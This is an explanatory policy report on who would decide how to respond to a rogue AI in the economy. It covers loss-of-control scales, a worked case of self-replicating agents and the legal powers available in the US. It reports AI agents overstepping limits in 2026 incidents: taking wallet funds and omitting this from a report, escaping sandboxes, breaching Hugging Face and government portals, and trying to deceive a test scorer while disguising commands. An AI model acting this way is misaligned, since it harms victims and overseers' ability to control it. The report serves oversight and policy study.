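# Responding to a rogue AI in the global economy: who decides, and what authority an international commission would need

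## What is a rogue AI in the economy, and what must someone decide?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. The model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. An agent normally works for a person or organisation, called its principal, and stops when the principal ends the program or withdraws its passwords.

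A rogue AI is an AI system that takes actions its developer and operator have not authorised and that they cannot reliably direct or stop. An agent that ignores an instruction but halts when an engineer ends the program does not qualify, because one company can repair the fault. An agent that a fraudster deploys on purpose does not qualify either. It may be hard to stop, but the police can look for the operator who authorised it. A rogue AI is harder to deal with than either of these, and if it also has money and runs in several countries, many authorities will each have power over only part of it.

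### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is the wider term for any situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Official definitions differ on where it begins. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models applies the term whenever people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, reserves it for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that cheats on a test arguably meets the first definition but clearly not the second.

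Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to get round the disagreement by looking at what people describe when they describe loss of control. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a cost on. They then proposed three degrees:

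- **Deviation** causes some harm and is easy to contain. A coding agent wiped a production database after instructions to change nothing. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The example is fictional: an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on after people pull the machines offline.
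- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. Human extinction is the main instance, and for harm of that order the *Playbook* also cites a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of agriculture.

The threshold between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion in economic losses. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold from a 2011 exercise, in which American security agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. They use economic loss as a stand-in for both the severity of the harm and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt, and they concede that the stand-in is imperfect.

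*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out a different scale, which counts warning signs and has no dollar threshold. Its six levels run from 0 (no signs) to 5 (corrective measures fail and harm spreads). One of its seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers recruiting people to help and obtaining access or permissions beyond what the operator allowed. Features of level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

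### How software can earn, hold and spend

Holding money is the easiest step. A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key, and any person or program that has the key can move the funds without an identity check. Many wallets hold stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar, so the holder avoids the price swings of other cryptocurrencies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level, although a stablecoin's issuer may be able to block particular addresses. An AI could also hold money without crypto. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of trading agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as any system that holds funds or payment credentials and plans and makes transactions without a human approving each one. This includes systems that use stored-value accounts or borrowed payment credentials.

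Earning is harder. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The evidence that agents meet this condition honestly is thin. One developer reported that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. A cheap recent model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week without pause, so an agent with both figures would have $32 left for everything else. On complete freelance projects, agents succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, but that measurement dates from 2025 and says little about current models. Crime may pay better than blogging. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue could find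 that illicit work earns more than the lawful kind, even if nobody designed it for that.

To spend money, an agent mainly needs to find sellers who will accept it. Some firms that sell access to AI models take cryptocurrency, as do some cloud services, which rent out computing by the hour. A platform called RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent can also copy itself onto rented servers, and Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence. At level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. At level 2, the agent pays its own costs but still depends on one host, which can turn it off no matter how much money it has. At level 3, it starts copies elsewhere and survives as long as new copies appear faster than anyone removes old ones. At level 4, it also rewrites its own methods when platforms change their defences.

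Some doors open only to a legal person, an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI cannot open a bank account in its own name. It could, however, pay someone to open one, as soniafpearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, observes, and that person would then serve as its legal and financial shield. The same arrangement works for a company: a nominee signs the papers as owner or manager while the instructions come from elsewhere. (The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company with no human members at all could serve, a contested claim that belongs to the debate on legal personhood for AI.)

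*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but very little independence, because whoever runs the servers can still shut the agent down. This is true of any agent with one host. Qu and colleagues accept the point for level 2, and their reply rests entirely on level 3, where the agent has several hosts and none of them can shut it down alone.

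### What has happened and what has not

The best-documented case of an agent taking funds without permission involved almost no money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model had the task of getting a crypto trading app to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose tokens have little real value. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock an account, were public. It found one with enough tokens, paid the fees from it and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The episode is a Deviation. It shows acquisition without permission and a sort of concealment, but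 no persistence, because the model ran on its developer's own systems, where the developer could stop it.

People have also deliberately released agents with money. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social-media account and a crypto wallet, and Spore.fun is an environment in which agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues regard these as partial versions at best, since most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually selling novelty coins. Soniafpearson adds that platforms already offer agents that have no activity logs or off switch and can duplicate themselves when someone tries to stop them, but does not say how well any of this works.

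An AI that leaves its developer's control, pays for its own copies and keeps running despite opposition, all at once, remains conjecture. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. In June, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Signals in the Noise* that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test for which the company had removed or reduced safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. But those agents were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set them, and they had no income.

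### The worked case

The following case is invented. An American company develops an AI system, and copies of it, including the weights, end up running on rented servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. Nobody authorised this, and the developer cannot stop the copies by cutting off access, because they do not depend on its servers. The AI controls $40 million, of which $25 million is in a dollar stablecoin and $15 million is in the bank accounts of a Wyoming company with a human nominee. It pays 200 contractors in several countries. Its frauds have cost victims $60 million, but nobody has died.

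This case is at least level 3 on Qu and colleagues' ladder, which puts it beyond anything on record. Its place on the other scales is less clear. Its losses of $60 million are about 4 per cent of the *Playbook*'s $1.4 billion line, so by cost it is only a Deviation. But a Deviation is also supposed to be simple to stop at little or no cost, and this case is not. Stix and colleagues combine severity and persistence into one measure, but here severity is modest and persistence is high. Counting signs gives a more alarming result. The case involves unauthorised resources, deception, measurable harm and probably self-preservation, which suggests level 4. A government that judged the case by its losses would leave it to the fraud police, while one that judged it by the signs would want something closer to an emergency response.

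### The chain of decisions

Any response, whoever leads it, has to pass through seven decisions.

| Decision | What someone must settle | Who is placed to settle it in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is an AI running these servers and accounts with no human in charge? | The three hosts, the bank and the stablecoin issuer, each for its own part |
| Attribute | Which system is it, and does any person or state direct it? | The developer for the model; police for the nominee and contractors |
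| Declare an emergency | Do the facts justify exceptional powers? | Each government, for its own territory |
| Order measures | Which servers, accounts and payments must stop? | Irish, Singaporean and Brazilian authorities for the servers; American ones for the company |
| Carry them out | Who acts, and in what sequence? | Hosts, bank and issuer |
| Review | Was the order justified, and whom did it wrong? | Courts in each country that issued one |
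| End | Has the last copy stopped, and who lifts the orders? | Nobody, for the case as a whole |

Detecting a rogue AI falls to companies that have no particular reason to look for one. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI, found that cloud providers and sellers of model access see the most telling traces, while the people who monitor AI for safety mostly do not. The study rates unexpected replication across servers as highly informative but hard to spot from public sources, and much easier with a regulator's access to private records. In the worked case, the Irish host sees a customer who pays on time, and the bank sees a small Wyoming company with a busy payroll. Either might notice something odd, but the pattern appears only when someone combines their records. Developers can be slow to notice too. OpenAI had internal logs of the Sepolia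 run and still took three months to find the spending. The developer in the worked case has no logs from copies that run on other people's machines.

Attribution means establishing which system, company or state is behind an act. The developer can say whether the weights on a seized server are its own, if the host or the police let it look, though later training may have altered them. It is less obvious what counts as one culprit. An agent is roughly a script that calls a model repeatedly, as soniafpearson notes, and one script can call several models while one model serves many scripts. Three servers in three countries might therefore hold one rogue AI or three. Someone also has to rule out a human principal. If the nominee is giving the instructions, the case is a fraud carried out with capable software, and most of the questions about emergency powers no longer apply.

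Whether to declare an emergency depends on a trigger, meaning the facts that an authority must establish before it may use an emergency power. The $1.4 billion threshold comes from an American planning exercise and is not a legal trigger. Each of the four governments would apply its own test to its own share of the facts, and each share looks smaller than the whole. Brazil, for example, may have one server, a few dozen contractors and hardly any victims.

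The worst plan is to remove the copies slowly, one by one. If the AI can start one new copy a day and the authorities together can remove only one every three days, it gains two copies every three days. Acting on all three hosts within the same hour would avoid this, but no single authority in the case can order it. The AI must also pay rent for new copies, so an asset freeze, which forbids anyone to move specified property but doesn't change who owns it, would slow the copying if it caught everything. Freezing only the Wyoming company's bank accounts would leave the AI with five-eighths of its funds and probably alert it that the authorities want to freeze the rest. Freezing the stablecoin would then depend on its issuer, which may be in yet another country. Qu and colleagues are confident that no central authority can rule such systems out altogether. The authorities have better prospects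 in the worked case, because there are three known hosts and a single issuer for most of the money, but only if they all act together.

Review exists because some of these orders will be wrong. A host might shut down a lawful customer on the same machine as the AI, and some of the 200 contractors surely believed they had an ordinary job. People harmed by an order can complain only to the courts of the country that gave it, and a judge in Dublin has no say over what a bank did in the United States.

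Ending the response takes two separate findings, because in the *Playbook* interrupting a harm means both preventing further actions by the AI and halting whatever it has already set going. The contractors may keep following their last instructions for weeks after the last server is shut down, and frauds already in motion may keep claiming victims. As soniafpearson argues by comparison with antibiotics, a shutdown that misses a few copies leaves behind those best at evading it. A premature all-clear could therefore be worse than a late one, though a late one keeps the victims waiting for whatever the $40 million can repay. Each host can confirm that its own machine is off, but someone else has to judge whether a fourth machine is running a copy.

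## Who decided in the incidents of 2026?

The companies that built the AI systems made most of the decisions in the incidents of 2026. Governments and other victims usually found out later, from the developer or from outside researchers. The fullest record is of the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It shows, at some points hour by hour, how people detected, identified and stopped a large group of AI agents.

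### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. But the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

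OpenAI staff saw parts of this well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

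On-call staff made the key decision on 27 June. OpenAI has only since begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and who may end a run. The decision's consequences affected another company two weeks later.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own passwords. The agents had administrative access across several clusters of machines within 13 hours of first running code on one of those servers.

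Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a system that uses a language model to sort security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands, so they ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

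Hugging Face could not identify the attacker. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion, and that it had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned an attack on its own systems, which nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which reports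 on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

Attribution took nine days from the first theft of secrets, and it required both companies' records and their willingness to talk. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, predicts that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. He also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. However, Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandboxes. The difference is relevant because the Act's main offences require intentional or knowing conduct. Hugging Face's chief executive said that he saw no malicious intent, but according to The Record's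 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to the police.

Even OpenAI, which developed the agents, was slow to stop them. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. One of them also solved its assigned challenge, three minutes before the shutdown started. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that everything running on the main model's family was off. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that it had missed. Because OpenAI overlooked a version of its own model for six days on systems it controls, there is some reason to doubt an all-clear that covers rented servers in three countries.

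OpenAI has since tightened its rules. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if a team cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects it to pause the activity. The company also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the one independent investigation that OpenAI arranged did not cover this claim.

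### An investigation by consent

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

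By their account, many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the program. Within hours the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, though OpenAI apparently had no such check. The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune had earlier described them as looking for answers to the test. The correction matters for prevention, because securing the answers would not have removed the main motive.

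The agents also interfered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared at some point to run one command while running another. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

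OpenAI's consent shaped what the investigators could ask. Redwood Research's web copy of the report lists seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation and remedies. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The investigators could request data but could not fetch it themselves or query the main model. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public, although the investigators say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

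This was still a serious investigation. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. But the terms left the staff decision of 27 June unexamined, even though it fell within the agreed dates. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

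### Victims who did not know

Hugging Face knew that something had broken in, but UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, seems not to have known that agents were scanning its statistics site. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) reports about 16,500 scans between 13 April and 19 June, based on data published by Transluce, a research laboratory. The agents were probably looking for public trade figures. When ordinary requests failed, they guessed at addresses and disguised some of those addresses to get past a restriction.

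Rowan H-J calls it "highly likely" that these were OpenAI's agents. He examined 54 internet addresses used for related edits and searches on a public wiki, and found that 45 had also made edits in an earlier wave of wiki activity that OpenAI had acknowledged as its agents' work. Some of the scans also carried labels such as CHATGPTTEST1. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. In Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), UNCTAD confirms that OpenAI had notified it about a "rogue AI model", says it lost no confidential information and suffered no disruption, and calls for mandatory reporting.

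The Australian case was smaller in volume but arguably worse. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au încercat să „forțeze” un site al ONU* reports that an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got past the restrictions of a government portal and opened files not meant for the public. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent accessed the files on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

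These were two cases among many. HuffPost Greece's *Νέα υπόθεση για την OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of governments, universities and other bodies that its agents may have bypassed safeguards or affected their websites. Reuters (2026) described six independent investigations which found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to pass messages, in a way that resembled spam more than hacking. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was giving priority to the most serious incidents, and it expects the review to last months, according to Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*. This is a sensible way to work through a backlog, but it means that the company decides which victims come first before most of them can say what they lost.

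Tests of models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also led to breaches. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

| Incident | Countries touched | Who noticed | Who could stop it | Days until the affected party or government knew | Could a public body compel evidence? |
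|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | United States | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately, through an attack on its own systems | OpenAI could end the runs; Hugging Face could only shut the agents out | 9, until Hugging Face learned whose agents they were | Yes, American prosecutors in a criminal case |
| Medicare statistics portal | Australia, United States | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI | 84 | Australia's parliament, but with little reach over records in California |
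| Scans of UNCTAD's site | Switzerland (UNCTAD's seat), United States | An outside researcher; OpenAI also notified UNCTAD | OpenAI | At most 168 from the first scan | UNCTAD could not; American authorities could if they opened a case |
| Anthropic's test breaches | United States, where the developer is based | Anthropic disclosed them | Anthropic | Roughly 90 to 120, from the earliest tests to the public disclosure | Yes, American authorities under their ordinary powers |

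The last column makes public authorities look better equipped than they are. American prosecutors and congressional committees can use subpoenas to compel people to produce evidence or testify, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from companies. But prosecutors investigate crimes, and the FTC investigates unfair business practices or harm to competition. None of these bodies has a standing duty to find out how an AI system came to misbehave.

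In all these cases the developer still held the model, which limits what we can learn from them about a rogue AI. The attack on Hugging Face spread across several companies' machines. A script on Hugging Face's servers fetched new commands every five seconds, and agents relayed traffic through a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. But the model's weights stayed with OpenAI, and once OpenAI ended the runs, no agent was left to write the commands. In the worked case, the escaped copies would keep running even if the developer ended its own runs.

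The delays in these incidents are also an imperfect guide to the worked case. The delay was nine days when two companies cooperated and both had detailed logs, but the developer in the worked case would have no such logs. On the other hand, people who have lost $60 million to fraud complain, which could expose the AI sooner, whereas a statistics site may never notice an odd visitor. The incidents don't show whether anyone could stop an AI that had left its developer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN press release on the Hugging Face attack from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, includes a similar caution.

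### Compelling the evidence

Australia responded with a parliamentary inquiry and a government review. The review can examine the government's own side of the case, such as why the portal let the agent through and whether its records showed the access during the 84 days before anyone told the government. A parliamentary committee can also summon witnesses and documents, but it has no good way to enforce a summons in San Francisco, where the people who know most about the agent work, so Australia will depend on OpenAI's goodwill for the rest of the evidence.

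Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, propose a federal investigator in the United States with subpoena power. This is separate from the power to order a shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act would create. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation show what a subpoena would add. An investigator with one could choose the dates and questions, ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June, and examine the company's safeguards without its permission. Air-crash investigators already work roughly this way. A federal investigator could also obtain records that Australia cannot, although sharing them abroad would need its own legal basis.

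There is a reasonable case against the proposal, partly because it could make people less candid. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report. Companies could not turn away a federal investigator, but their staff might write less down or say less, especially if their statements could reach a prosecutor. A subpoena might also miss some of the best analysis, because American law often protects material that experts prepare for lawyers. OpenAI, for example, retained CrowdStrike, the security company that checked its main findings, to assist its outside counsel.

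Secrecy is another difficulty. OpenAI allowed the METR and Redwood team to publish only thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. A public agency holding complete transcripts would have to protect trade secrets and working instructions for breaking into real systems, and it would be an obvious target for thieves. It would also need a lot of computing power and a model it trusted to read the transcripts. Otherwise it would rely on the products of the companies under investigation.

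The voluntary arrangement has not been especially candid with victims, which weakens the worry about candour. Australia waited 84 days to be told, and UNCTAD's own experience has led it to want compulsory reporting. Duties to preserve logs and notify victims quickly would fix much of this without requiring anyone to hand over model weights. Secrecy and staffing are real problems, but they are stronger arguments for keeping an agency small and well protected than for having none.

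An American subpoena would work well against OpenAI or Anthropic, whose records are mostly within reach of American courts. But in the worked case, the most useful records belong to hosts in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and an investigator in Washington would usually need those countries' help to get them. The AI might move to a fourth host before the investigator gets the records.

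## Who decides inside a national government?

No official in the United States has a general legal power to order an AI system shut down, though the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create that power. The president and his departments have older powers over sanctions, exports, factories and telephone lines, each of which applies to part of the problem. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers against Anthropic, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide.

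### What an American president can order

The broadest of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, on which most American sanctions rest. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he can block property and forbid transactions. Banks must obey at once, without waiting for a court. The Act is awkward to use against a rogue AI for two reasons. If an American company built the system, it is hard to argue that the threat comes largely from abroad. The Act also requires that a foreign country or foreign national have an interest in the property, and an AI has no nationality.

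Judges have enforced the limits in the Act's text against presidents even in declared emergencies. The Act protects the exchange of informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection to block orders against the video app TikTok. More recently, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the president had imposed under the Act, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* reports.

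Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like an off switch. It lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency. The president can also close or take over wire communication facilities, which probably include the cables that carry the internet, but must first proclaim a war or a threat of war, and the government must pay the owners fair compensation. A rented server probably would not count as such a facility. Cutting the cables would also disconnect hospitals, banks and the people trying to find the AI.

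The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, and collect information about an industry. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In an emergency, the Act could give investigators priority access to computing power or expert help, but it is a poor basis for making a company stop something.

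A 2016 US presidential directive divides responsibility for responding to cyberattacks. The FBI and the Justice Department pursue the attacker, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence pools what the government knows. In a significant incident, they form a coordination group, which cannot give orders to private companies. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but mostly just advises everyone else.

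The FBI can do more if a judge agrees. In 2021 it obtained a warrant to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned mail servers in the United States without first asking the owners. This is arguably the closest precedent for removing a rogue AI from American machines, but it gives no authority over machines abroad.

### The directive of June 2026

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked AI developers to cooperate with the government before releasing their most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other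 trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer can decline to take part. The order also does little once a model has escaped. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but a rogue AI has no user to prosecute.

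Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and from the more capable Mythos 5. The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

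The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that requires a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

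Both grounds were open to challenge. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. People who use a model over the internet also receive neither its weights nor its code, and the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter also applied to people with no connection to those countries or to intelligence work, such as a Canadian accountant.

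The government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers which statute the government used from press reports about who sent the letter. It notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique revealed only minor flaws and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not judge who was right without the government's evidence.

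Negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Secretary wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admits in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

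The government obtained security commitments from Anthropic as well as a software fix. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to the commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and GovCon Wire lists pre-release access and evaluation among them. Executive Order 14409 had asked developers to provide early access voluntarily. Another developer agreed on 26 June to limit the launch of its new models at the government's request. After seeing what happened to Anthropic that fortnight, other companies might well find it hard to refuse such requests.

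No court ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, and the company dropped its case, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit might have failed anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger has to show that officials plainly exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, and an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before anyone can prove either.

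The speed of the episode is encouraging for responding to a rogue AI. One department got two models switched off on the day it sent its letter, without declaring an emergency. But this was possible only because Anthropic controlled the servers and complied. In the worked case, the same letter would cut off the developer's lawful customers but not the rogue AI.

### An accord and a task force

After the summer's incidents, the administration again chose to cooperate with AI companies. On 29 September, executives of leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards. This agreement, the White House Accord, is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

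On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its name comes from Trump's recent order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, take part from outside the government.

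The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services. The force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will look at how the government could respond better under its existing authorities.

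The force has no statutory powers of its own, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised its lack of congressional authorisation. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, so Ferguson's commission can demand documents from a company. But none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports within hours, or from the Treasury, which administers sanctions. If a rogue AI appeared before February, the force could bring the right people together, but the departments would have to issue the orders.

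### What developers must report

State law already requires some of the reports that the task force is to consider. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours.

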